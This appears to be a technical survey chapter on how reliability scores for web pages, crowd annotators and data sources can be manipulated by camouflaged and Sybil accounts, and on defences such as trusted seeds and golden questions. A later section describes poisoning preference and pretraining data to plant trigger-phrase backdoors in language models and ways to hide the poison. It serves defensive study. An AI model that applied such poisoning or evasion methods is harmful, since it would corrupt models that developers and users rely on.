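In *Improved Algorithms for Topic Distillation in a Hyperlinked Environment* (1998), Bharat and Henzinger found that such groups distorted real searches. They built a tool to trace the calculation and saw that HITS gave too much influence to pages on one host (the part of a web address that names the server) that all linked to the same page elsewhere. To correct this, if k pages on one host link to the same page on another host, they count each link as 1/k towards that page's authority score, so the k links together count as one link. They applied a similar rule to hub scores.

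They tested the correction on 28 queries, with three volunteers rating the results. The share of the top ten authorities that most volunteers considered both relevant and good rose from 46% to 58%, and the same share for hubs rose from 56% to 73%. These groups had therefore made results considerably worse in 1998, although many of their owners probably weren't trying to manipulate anything.

The correction works only if the host name reveals who owns a page. Lempel and Moran searched for "java" in 1999 and found that the top ten HITS authorities all belonged to one company, EarthWeb, which ran its sites under different domain names. They had deleted links within each domain, but the links between EarthWeb's domains remained.

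For the query "movies", pages from go.msn.com had the 30 highest authority scores. The hubs linking to them were the film pages of online guides to Denver, Boston and other cities, which also belonged to Microsoft's network but had a different domain name. Nearly every hub linked to all 30 pages. The collection contained 4,539 pages, yet those 30 accounted for about 84% of the sum of the squared authority scores. Lempel and Moran named this the tightly-knit-community effect.

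The argument that links resist manipulation better than words do depends on a page's author not controlling the links that other people make to it. This holds only while the pages at the two ends of a link have different owners. In the probability models, an attacker who owns both breaks the premise that sources err independently.

HITS scores a densely linked group the same way whether its links are sincere or come from an attacker's hubs. For the query "abortion", the top ten HITS authorities were all pro-life pages, while the SALSA list contained six pro-choice pages and four pro-life ones. Pro-life sites apparently linked to each other more densely.

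SALSA limits the damage in the example with 84 pages. Its random walker can never leave the group where it started, so, as Lempel and Moran proved, each group's share of the total score equals its share of the pages. The attacker's 4 pages together get 4.8% of the total score, and all 84 pages end up with the same score. An attacker who wants a larger share has to add more pages, which is also easy.

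### An account that earns trust and spends it

Scores that subtract points for disagreement are harder for a dense group to dominate, because the group loses points when it makes false claims about items that honest sources also judge. An attacker can avoid most of that loss by using camouflaged accounts, which answer most items correctly to earn high scores, so their false answers on a few chosen items carry more weight.

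In the nine-pair table, X is always the better response, and with signed scores A and B outweigh the three annotators who chose Y on pair 9. A new account, F, then joins and chooses X on pairs 1 to 8 and Y on pair 9.

In the first round, F scores 38, A and B score 34 each, and C, D and E score 22 each. F comes first because it agrees with A and B on eight pairs and with C, D and E on the ninth. The table gives the scores after they settle, with the highest set to 1. In the last row, a clumsy attacker who chooses Y on all nine pairs replaces F.

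| Annotators | A and B, each | C, D and E, each | Added account | Total for X on pair 9 | Total for Y on pair 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 1.00 | 0.52 | – | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| With camouflaged F | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.64 |
| With an account that always chooses Y | 1.00 | 0.45 | –1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |

The clumsy attacker gets a negative score, so its vote for Y counts against Y and makes the correct label harder to overturn. F flips pair 9 back to the wrong answer.

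EM fails too. F matches the majority on all nine pairs, so the first step gives it a reliability of 100% and an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record reduces F's weight to 2.30, compared with 1.50 for A and B and 0.98 for C, D and E, but Y still wins the weighted vote on pair 9 by 5.25 to 3.01.

Defeating the likelihood criterion from *From Appearance to Essence* takes slightly more injected data. Under this criterion, the correct labels are about 30 times as probable as the majority's before F is added, and about 1.3 times as probable afterward. Adding a second account with the same answers as F makes the majority's labels about 18 times as probable as the correct ones.

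The assumption of constant reliability fails here. F is right on 89% of the pairs, more often than C, D or E, so its high score is accurate as an average. But the one-coin model applies that average to every pair, including the one F was certain to get wrong. Unlike an honest annotator, whose mistakes tend to fall on hard items, an attacker chooses which items to get wrong.

No one can tell the difference from the table. F looks like a careful annotator who made one mistake on a difficult pair. If Y were the better response on pair 9, F would be the only annotator with a perfect record.

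A longer record gives the account more weight. After 99 right answers and one wrong one, with the same two imaginary answers added, its weight is ln(100/2) = 3.9. It can outvote two honest annotators together, one who is right 90% of the time (weight 2.2) and one who is right 80% of the time (weight 1.4).

### Disguised accounts in real crowds

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of attack on the Dawid-Skene model by adding simulated false accounts to three existing sets of crowdsourced labels. An optimiser chose the accounts' answers to change as many final labels as possible while keeping the accounts' estimated accuracy high. The accounts therefore agreed with the crowd on items where they had little chance of changing the result, and disagreed where the result was easier to change.

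| Items | Number of items | Honest workers | Honest labels per item | Final labels changed when 27% of workers were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile genuine? | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Are these products the same? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | no more than 30% |
| Is this tweet positive? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | no more than 2% |

Having twenty labels per tweet evidently made the tweet data hard to attack. But the attack did less damage to the product data, which had only three labels per item, than to the smile data, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the results. People may find smiles harder to judge, which would leave more close votes for an attack to overturn.

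On the smile data, two disguised false accounts with 250 labels each changed the result for more than 213 images, over 10% of the total, although they supplied less than 3% of the labels. False accounts that answered at random or always opposed the estimated truth did much less harm. When 5% of the workers were false, the disguised accounts had high estimated accuracy compared with the honest workers, while those that always opposed the estimated truth had very low scores.

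The main experiments test a worst case, in which the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label. When Miao and colleagues gave the attacker the honest labels for only some items, the disguised attack still did more damage than the simpler ones, but by a smaller margin. In another paper, Miao, Li and colleagues applied the idea of disguise to crowd sensing, in which participants contribute measurements.

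The share of changed labels also overstates the harm. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that some labels were wrong before the attack, so changing them made them right. They measured accuracy against known answers instead.

Numerical answers are vulnerable as well. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked CRH, a truth-discovery method that takes a weighted average of the workers' values. Each worker's weight is

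- ln(total squared distance of all workers' values from the averages / squared distance of this worker's values from the averages)

In one dataset, 38 people had rated the emotion in 700 texts from –100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were false, the attack raised the average squared error on 60 targeted texts to 93.69. The square root of that is 9.7, so the attack typically moved a text's score by about ten points.

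Ten points is still a lot for the effort involved. In the experiment, 10% meant four false accounts, and only one of them rated each targeted text, alongside ten honest workers. If ten honest ratings average 0 and an eleventh worker enters 100, a plain average moves by 9.1 points. The reliability weights therefore seem to have given little or no protection against a single hostile rating. In a test with 20% false accounts, those accounts ended up with higher weights than the honest workers. Fang, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the same strategy as in the attack on Dawid-Skene, in which the false accounts give up on some targets and agree with the majority there, which gives them more weight on the others.

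Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods under several attacks, using the same product data and tweets. In their targeted attack, the false accounts answered truthfully except on a chosen 20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets. As more false accounts joined, accuracy on the targeted items fell, but overall accuracy generally rose because most of the added labels were correct. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy would think the new accounts were improving the data.

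Dawid-Skene was among the most robust methods when the attackers lied about everything, but among the worst on the targeted items. A modified form of majority voting and a neural network that doesn't calculate an explicit score for each worker held up best. More precise reliability estimates helped against careless attackers but made careful ones more dangerous. Widening the attack eventually backfired because accounts that lied about too many items lost their high reliability scores.

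The attackers in these simulations had an unrealistic advantage because they lied on exactly the chosen items and were right on all the others. An account can't do that without knowing the correct answers, though Tahmasebian and colleagues describe the simple attacks as requiring no inside knowledge. Real attackers also make honest mistakes, which lower their scores.

### Many accounts with one owner

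Studies usually state the size of an attack as a percentage of workers. On an open platform, that percentage depends mainly on how easily an attacker can open accounts. Tahmasebian and colleagues give the example of Waze, a navigation app that collects traffic reports from drivers. Someone who wants an empty road could create many accounts and report a traffic jam there. Accounts that one party runs but the system counts as separate sources are called Sybil accounts.

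An attacker can also escape a bad record by opening a new account. A scoring method can give a proven liar's account a weight of zero or less, but that penalty doesn't follow the liar to the next account. How much the attacker gains depends on the score the method gives newcomers. With the two imaginary answers, a new account has a reliability of 50% and no weight. RE-PO's best starting value of 0.9 gives a newcomer the same weight as an annotator with a long record of being right 90% of the time. That may be a sensible default for a company's own staff, but it would greatly help an attacker on a public website.

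With enough accounts, the attacker no longer needs camouflage. Suppose several accounts join the original nine-pair table and choose Y every time:

| Added accounts | Pairs that majority voting gets right | Pairs that signed scores get right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| Three | 2, with 6 ties | 9 |
| Four | 2 | 0 |

With three such accounts, signed scores do much better than majority voting. The accounts get negative scores because they disagree with everyone else, so their votes count in reverse. When a fourth account is added, the four accounts get positive scores and all five honest annotators get negative ones. The honest annotators' votes for X then count for Y, and all nine labels are wrong, even though honest annotators still outnumber the attacker's accounts five to four.

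Reversing every answer would fit the votes equally well, so the methods assume that the average source is more accurate than chance. The fourth account lowers the average accuracy from 50% to 44%, so under this assumption the methods choose the reversed answers.

An attacker can break that premise without a majority of the accounts. If honest annotators are right with probability p and the attacker's accounts are always wrong, the average drops below one half once the attacker's share of the accounts exceeds 1 – 1/(2p):

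| Accuracy of honest annotators | Share of accounts needed to reverse the scores |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44% |
| 79% | 37% |
| 60% | 17% |

Preference data is especially vulnerable because annotators often disagree. On items where honest people are right only 60% of the time, wrong answers outnumber right ones once there is more than one false account for every five honest ones.

The experiments by Tahmasebian and colleagues fit this pattern. Their honest workers were right about 79% of the time. When the attackers lied about everything, majority voting lost accuracy almost in proportion to their number. Four methods that estimate reliability, including Dawid-Skene and the message-passing algorithm of Karger and colleagues, resisted better at first, but their accuracy fell to zero once attackers made up more than 40% to 50% of the workers. Zero is much worse than guessing, and it is what a complete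 reversal would produce. When the attackers knew all the honest answers and optimised their own, a smaller share of them was enough to cause the collapse.

Copy detection helps somewhat against accounts that lie about everything, since they share many false claims. It has little evidence to use when Sybil accounts are also camouflaged. Two copies of F share eight true claims, which is normal for good annotators, and one false claim. If that false claim wins the vote, it counts as true and is no longer evidence of copying.

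### Poisoned preferences and user feedback

An attacker who adds wrong labels to preference data usually wants to change how the trained model behaves. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied malicious annotators who reward harmful responses to prompts that contain a secret phrase. Training on their labels can create a backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The annotators had to poison roughly 5% of the preference data for the backdoor to survive the full RLHF process.

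Supplying 5% of the labels is hard on an open platform with thousands of annotators, but in a small team one person may do it. The Skywork project employed fewer than twenty trained annotators, and an average member of a team that size supplies at least 5% of the labels.

Reliability scores can make such an attack harder if several annotators judge each pair. An annotator who labels only poisoned pairs will constantly disagree with the others and lose their weight. To hide, attackers would have to label most pairs honestly, so they would need to supply many more labels to poison a fixed share of the data. If only a tenth of their labels are poisoned, they need to supply half of all labels to poison 5% of the total.

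Datasets with only one label per pair lack that protection. A method such as RE-PO could still flag a label that is unlikely under the model, but labels designed to teach the model one consistent behaviour are harder to detect than the random noise in RE-PO's tests.

Feedback from ordinary users has the same gap, because each user normally rates replies that nobody else has seen. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues reported that a single user could influence a model by writing prompts and giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After training on this feedback, the model repeated planted falsehoods or wrote less secure code for other people. The experiments show that this attack is possible, but not how well it would work against a company that filters its feedback.

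### When the number of poisoned documents is fixed

Language models learn most of what they know from pretraining on an enormous amount of text from the web and elsewhere. An attacker who had to control even 0.1% of that text would need a vast number of pages. But in October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported that an attacker may need only a roughly fixed number of documents, however large the training set is.

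*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The result doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more harmful behaviour.

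If the pattern holds more widely, weights calculated per source can miss poisoning, because the damage depends on the number of poisoned documents, while a reliability score is an average over everything a source has supplied. A website with 100,000 pages could host all 250 poisoned documents and still be 99.75% clean, so any average would rank it among the better sources on the web.

An attacker can also easily hide the poisoned documents among harmless ones. Making 99% of their documents harmless takes 25,000 documents in total, which software can write, and this number doesn't grow with the training set. The preference attack that needs 5% of the data can't be hidden at the same rate, because even an attacker who supplied every label would poison only 1% of them.

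Lowering a source's weight would give limited protection against poisoning. If a poisoned document's effect is proportional to its weight in training, which is plausible but untested here, halving the weight raises the number of documents an attacker needs from 250 to 500, and cutting it to a tenth raises the number to 2,500. To stop the attack, the developer would have to reduce the weight almost to zero, which amounts to excluding the source.

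The scores are also unlikely to identify which source to exclude. A document that links an invented phrase to gibberish contains no claim about the world that other sources could contradict, and honest writers have no reason to mention the phrase. The poisoned documents can therefore leave the source's score unchanged.

If an attacker puts each of the 250 injected documents on a different website, there is no cluster to notice. Average-Log would give every source with a single claim a score of zero, but it would do the same to small honest websites with a single claim, and an attacker can avoid it by adding a few harmless pages to each site. Even a filter that judged 99.9% of 100 million documents correctly would make 100,000 mistakes, which is 400 times as many as the attack needs.

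## Tying the scores to an outside check

An attacker with enough accounts can reverse the reliability scores, and no formula that uses only the sources' own claims can prevent this. The developer needs an anchor, an outside check that the scores cannot alter, such as items with known answers or sources trusted in advance.

### A crowd and its mirror image

Suppose an attacker adds one fake annotator for every honest one, and each fake gives the opposite answer on every pair. If we swap X with Y throughout the table of answers, and swap each honest annotator with their fake opposite, we get the same table. A method that ignores names and treats X and Y alike must therefore give each fake the same score as its honest counterpart, so the weighted votes tie on every pair.

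The attacker doesn't need to see the honest answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes fake raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones, except that the attacker has shuffled the items. The fakes agree with each other as much as the reliable raters do and make errors just as often, but about the wrong items. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two groups.

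Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a related result in 2005 for reputation systems, in which accounts rate each other. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the conditions:

- The scoring function is symmetric, meaning that renaming the accounts changes nothing except the names attached to the scores.
- An attacker can open extra accounts and divide the trust it receives from others among them, as long as the total stays the same.
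- The function counts as rank-Sybil-proof if no attacker can improve its ranking in this way.

The theorem says that no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof, even if the attacker may open only one extra account. (A function that gives everyone the same score escapes the theorem, but it is useless.)

Symmetry causes the problem because it lets an attacker gain from copying the whole network. An attacker who ranks near the bottom opens a fake account for every account in the network, including its own, and repeats all the ratings among the copies. Swapping every account with its copy leaves the network unchanged, so a symmetric function gives each copy the same score as its original. The attacker therefore owns an account that ties with the top account.

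A related proof needs only one fake account. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, retell it for networks where accounts earn trust by working for each other. An honest newcomer works for the attacker, who already has some trust, and by reporting this work, the attacker gives the newcomer some trust too. If the attacker instead reports the same work by a fake account, the fake takes the newcomer's position and must get the same score. They dispute the original conclusion that the attacker gains without limit relative to its effort, because they count the honest work that earned the attacker its own trust as part of that effort.

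Singleton and Booth's symmetry axiom therefore leaves a truth-discovery algorithm with no reason to prefer an honest crowd to a well-made copy.

Many crowdsourcing models break the tie with an assumption instead of a check, usually that the average worker is better than chance. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* makes the stronger assumption that no worker is worse than chance on any question, because studies of crowdsourcing platforms found that the worst workers were only guessing. This assumption is reasonable for paid workers with no motive to mislead, but not for accounts opened in order to mislead.

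### Trusted seeds

EigenTrust and TrustRank give up symmetry by trusting some sources from the start. EigenTrust scores accounts in file-sharing networks, and TrustRank scores web pages to separate good ones from spam. Both work like PageRank, except that the random surfer always restarts at a trusted seed:

- EigenTrust: t(j) = (1 – a) × (the sum of t(i) × c(i, j) over all accounts i) + a × p(j)
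- TrustRank: t(j) = α × (the sum of t(i) / n(i) over all pages i that link to j) + (1 – α) × d(j)

In EigenTrust, c(i, j) is the share of account i's trust that goes to account j. It depends on the number of good downloads i has had from j minus the number of bad ones, with negative results set to zero. The values p(j) add up to 1 over the seeds and are 0 for all other accounts. In TrustRank, n(i) is the number of links on page i, and d(j) corresponds to p(j) for pages that people have checked by hand. The restart weight is a in EigenTrust and 1 – α in TrustRank. EigenBench, in which language models judge each other, spreads trust in the same way but has no seed term.

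The restart weight limits how much trust outsiders can collect. Suppose all the seeds are honest, honest accounts send a fraction f of their trust to the attacker's accounts, and the attacker's accounts send trust only to each other. Their total share of trust, S, then satisfies S = (1 – a) × (S + f(1 – S)), which gives

- S = (1 – a)f / (a + (1 – a)f)

The number of accounts doesn't appear in this formula, so opening more of them gains nothing unless honest accounts trust them. The table gives the attacker's share for several restart weights:

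| Restart weight a | Attacker's share if f = 1% | Attacker's share if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 49% |
| 0.15 | 5% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 5% |

Without restarts, trust that reaches the attacker never leaves, so the attacker eventually holds all the trust. Restarts reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Stannat and colleagues describe an attack on PageRank with a trusted starting point, in which the attacker opens a second account and links the two heavily to each other. With a = 0.15 and f = 1%, an attacker who passed all trust back to honest accounts would hold 0.8% of the total, while two accounts that recommend only each other would hold 5.4%.

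Annotators don't rate each other, but the same idea works on a table of claims. As in SALSA, the walker goes from an annotator to one of their claims at random, and then to a random annotator who made that claim. Suppose the developer trusts A in the nine-pair table, restarts the walk there with weight 0.15, and weights votes by the resulting trust. X is the correct answer on every pair:

| Added accounts | Trust behind X, pairs 1 to 6 | Trust behind X, pair 9 | Pairs labelled correctly |
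|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 51% | 9 |
| One camouflaged account, F | 86% | 45% | 8 |
| Four that always choose Y | 66% | 44% | 8 |
| Any number that always choose Y | at least 52% | at least 38% | at least 8 |

Under signed scores, four accounts that always chose Y were enough to reverse all nine labels. With one trusted annotator, any number of such accounts can change at most the label for pair 9. They never share a claim with A or B, so they can gain trust only through the mistakes of C, D and E.

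F is harder to stop because it gains trust from A by agreeing with A on eight pairs. Raising the restart weight to 0.3 gives X 56% of the trust on pair 9 and corrects the label, but only because it moves the decision closer to A's opinion. If the developer had chosen C as the seed, a higher restart weight would have strengthened the wrong answer.

A high restart weight also leaves little trust for honest sources far from the seeds. Sources at least five links away from every seed can together hold up to 44% of the trust when a = 0.15, but at most 3% when a = 0.5. A new website in a language that none of the seeds use might get almost no trust, however accurate it is. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) treats resistance to spam and distortion of the ranking as the two critical features of a ranking function.

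Choosing seeds takes skilled labor, and mistakes can do serious damage. An attacker who owns one seed in ten holds 10% of all trust, even if no honest source trusts them. An attacker can also place text on a site that the seeds already trust, for example through a public comment section. TrustRank scores the site as a whole, regardless of who wrote each paragraph.

### Limiting the flow of trust

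Other methods with seeds treat trust as a flow through a network. In a max-flow method, each link has a capacity, and an account's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the seed. An attacker can't raise its score by adding links between its own accounts, because all the trust they receive still has to come through links from honest accounts. According to Loiseau, max-flow scores therefore resist Sybil attacks in value but not in rank. An attacker can still overtake a rival by cutting links that carried trust to the rival, which lowers the rival's score.

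PathRank scores an account by its shortest path from the seed and resists both attacks. An attacker that cuts its own links can only harm accounts whose shortest path runs through it, and those accounts already rank lower than the attacker because they are farther from the seed.

Neither guarantee is enough for a weighted vote, because a vote adds up the scores. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 1 can open 100 accounts behind its own, and each can also have a score of 1. No account has a higher score than the attacker started with, but together the new accounts have 100 times that weight. A developer can prevent this by calculating the flow to all voters at once, so that they share the capacity of the links. The attacker's accounts then have a total weight of at most 1, however many there are.

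This defence works if honest accounts are well connected to each other and rarely vouch for fakes. An attacker who persuades 50 people to vouch for its accounts still gets 50 units of capacity. Most annotation projects have no record of who vouches for whom, so the defence suits social platforms better than preference datasets.

### Items with known answers

More often, developers who employ annotators mix in some items with known answers, called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose these questions for preference data and how well they work when annotators want to save effort.

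Liu and colleagues model an annotator who gets a basic wage, plus a bonus for doing well enough on the golden questions. If effort were fixed, adding questions would make the test reliable very quickly. But a longer test lets annotators work closer to the pass mark without much risk of losing the bonus, so they can reduce their effort. The researchers prove that, even with the best contract, the variance of the test result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. At that rate, going from 25 to 100 questions cuts the variance by a little under 60%.

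They recommend questions that have a clear answer and resemble the rest of the work. To find these questions, they run a reward model on the unlabelled pairs and select those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. They tested a model on six public datasets. On most of them, it agreed with the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. Human experts can then remove unsuitable questions.

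They tested this on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Some saw golden questions selected by the reward model, and others saw questions with an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared how accurately the remaining pairs were labelled by people who had answered every check correctly and by people who had not. The gap was larger with the golden questions, so these questions distinguished careful annotators from careless ones better than the instructions did.

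Golden questions can also protect honest minorities. The 70 annotators who prefer blunt responses and the 30 who prefer gentle ones agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. If the developer takes the golden questions only from those 80, all 100 annotators get perfect records and equal weights, while someone who answers by tossing a coin scores badly. This doesn't settle the other 20 pairs, but it avoids penalising the 30 for their taste.

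Camouflaged accounts can exploit the same selection. If the developer knows the answers to pairs 1 to 8 in the nine-pair table, A, B and F get all eight right, while C, D and E each get six. With the usual two imaginary answers added to each record, A, B and F each have a weight of 2.20, and the others 0.85. On pair 9, the two votes for X total 4.39 and the four votes for Y total 4.74, so F's vote still flips the label.

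Only a check on pair 9 exposes F, and after that check the developer no longer needs votes on the pair. The result can still help the developer judge F's labels on other pairs, but one mistake barely lowers F's average. F's weight falls to 1.50, compared with 0.56 for each of C, D and E. The developer would have to look at which items an account gets wrong as well as how many.

If the golden questions are a secret random sample of the work, an account that is wrong on a fraction e of items passes n of them without a mistake with probability (1 – e)ⁿ. The table gives the number needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake:

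| Share of items the account gets wrong | Secret checks needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An annotator who answers half the pairs by tossing a coin is wrong on about a quarter of the clear ones, so 11 checks are usually enough to catch a mistake. Catching an account that lies on 5% of items takes 59 checks, and they can't prove that the mistake was deliberate. An honest annotator who is right 99% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 checks, so dismissing everyone who misses a question would lose many good annotators.

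It is hard to keep secret which questions are checks if the developer reuses a small set, because someone with several accounts can compare what each one saw. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions and warn that annotators can exploit a smaller set. They select pairs on which a public reward model is confident, but an attacker can run that model too. The attacker could then avoid nearly all the checks by answering those pairs correctly and lying only on the others. Some checks should therefore come from the difficult pairs, where the right answer takes the most work to find.

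Paying annotators for agreeing with each other would avoid the need for known answers. Loiseau describes a more careful version called peer prediction, which uses one person's report to predict another's and pays according to the prediction's accuracy. Honest reporting is then stable, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone reporting "good" every time is also stable, and the reports alone can't rule it out, although Loiseau considers it less likely.

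### The requester's own ratings

A developer can rate a random sample of the items after everyone else has finished, instead of preparing golden questions in advance. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this can work even if most raters are malicious, collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. They also point out that golden questions don't suit open-ended tasks with many equally good answers, such as drawing a picture.

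In the simplest version of their theorem, n raters judge n items whose quality lies between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the requester's on average and their errors are independent. The requester wants to select the best fraction β of the items. The method has four steps:

1. Give each rater a random set of items.
2. Estimate which items each rater would put in the top fraction β, including items they never saw. The algorithm favours solutions in which many raters share the same list.
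3. Have the requester rate a random sample of the items.
4. Keep the fraction α of raters whose estimated lists fit the requester's ratings best, and combine their lists.

The reliable raters' lists should be nearly identical, so those raters form one large group. Attackers can create other groups of the same size, but if 20% of raters are reliable, at most five separate groups that large can exist. The requester can't tell from the ratings alone which group is honest, but can find out by rating a few items themselves. Assigning items to raters at random prevents attackers from rating only the items they want to promote.

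With a probability of at least 99%, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the best possible selection, provided that

- each rater judges on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items
- the requester judges on the order of log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) items

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the requester doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, but the bounds are far too high to use for planning how many ratings to collect. If 20% of raters are reliable, the requester wants the best 20% of items, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 6.25 million ratings per rater and about 2,800 by the requester, before multiplying by unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number per rater can probably be reduced. The number for the requester is already close to the minimum.

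Reliable raters can be stricter or more lenient than the requester, as long as they agree on which items are clearly better. Noisier raters weaken the guarantee. If the requester rates each item either good or bad, and each reliable rater matches those ratings 60% of the time, the possible loss rises from ε to 6ε.

The guarantee limits only the average loss, so an attacker can still do concentrated damage. A group that agrees with the requester on almost every item can pass the check and promote a few bad ones. If the requester selects 100,000 items and ε is 0.01, the theorem allows 1,000 worthless items to replace perfect ones, which is four times the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a backdoor.

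The requester's ratings also decide whose preferences count. If α is 0.3, either the 70 annotators or the 30 could be the reliable group. A requester who likes gentle responses would select the 30 and ignore the majority. Letting the requester choose is appropriate when annotators stand in for the designers, but not when they represent the public.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) avoids having one requester for everyone. In its protocol, users repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other, and honest users can do so reliably while each malicious user causes only limited damage. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, so the people who like gentle responses could rely on each other without outvoting the rest. A developer who trains one model for everybody would still have to decide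 how to combine the groups.

### Limits on influence

A developer can also limit the damage from any one source without identifying the bad ones. Kleinberg gave an early example when he suggested capping the number of links from one domain to the same page. The cap is very easy to apply, but an owner such as EarthWeb, with several domains, can get around it.

The equivalent for annotators is a limit on the share of labels one account can supply. With a 1% limit, a camouflaged attacker who needs to supply half of all the labels has to run 50 accounts. The limit is useful on a large public platform, but a team of twenty people couldn't label a whole dataset under it.

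A cap on weights stops any one account from becoming very influential. Capping reliability at 90% would cut the weight of the account with 99 right answers and one wrong one from 3.9 to 2.2. But with the usual two imaginary answers, a new account reaches the cap after only eight right answers, so the attacker can easily regain the lost influence by opening a second account.

The right ceiling is also hard to choose. In the nine-pair table with F added, limiting every weight to 1.50, the weight EM gave A and B, still leaves Y ahead on pair 9 by 4.45 to 3.01. With a ceiling below 0.98, the weight of C, D and E, all six annotators count equally. The result is then a majority vote, which also gets the pair wrong. Under Beskorovainyi's production rule, most annotators similarly reached the maximum weight, so the weights no longer distinguished them.

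In 2017, Srikanth Jagabathula and colleagues proposed scoring annotators with penalties for unusual answers, meant to identify bad accounts from the pattern of agreement. In a simple version, each distinct answer to a contested item carries a penalty of 1, split equally among the annotators who gave it. An annotator who is alone in an answer receives the full penalty, while four who agree receive a quarter each.

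In the original nine-pair table, A and B each get a total penalty of 2.00, and C, D and E get 3.33 each, so the ranking is right. After F joins, F has the lowest penalty, at 1.45, compared with 1.70 for A and B. If four accounts that always choose Y join instead, they get 1.84 each, compared with 2.40 for A and B. The simple penalty catches isolated mistakes but rewards accounts that coordinate, because they split the penalty for their false answers.

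These limits all depend on how hard it is to open another account. Traupman mentions making new users perform a demanding computation or pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. Loiseau notes that an entry fee can discourage people from misbehaving and then returning under a new name. These measures also burden honest newcomers, and they don't stop an attacker who expects the extra accounts to be worth the effort and money. Checking identity documents makes extra accounts harder to open, but it doesn't stop an attacker from paying real people to give the same false answers.
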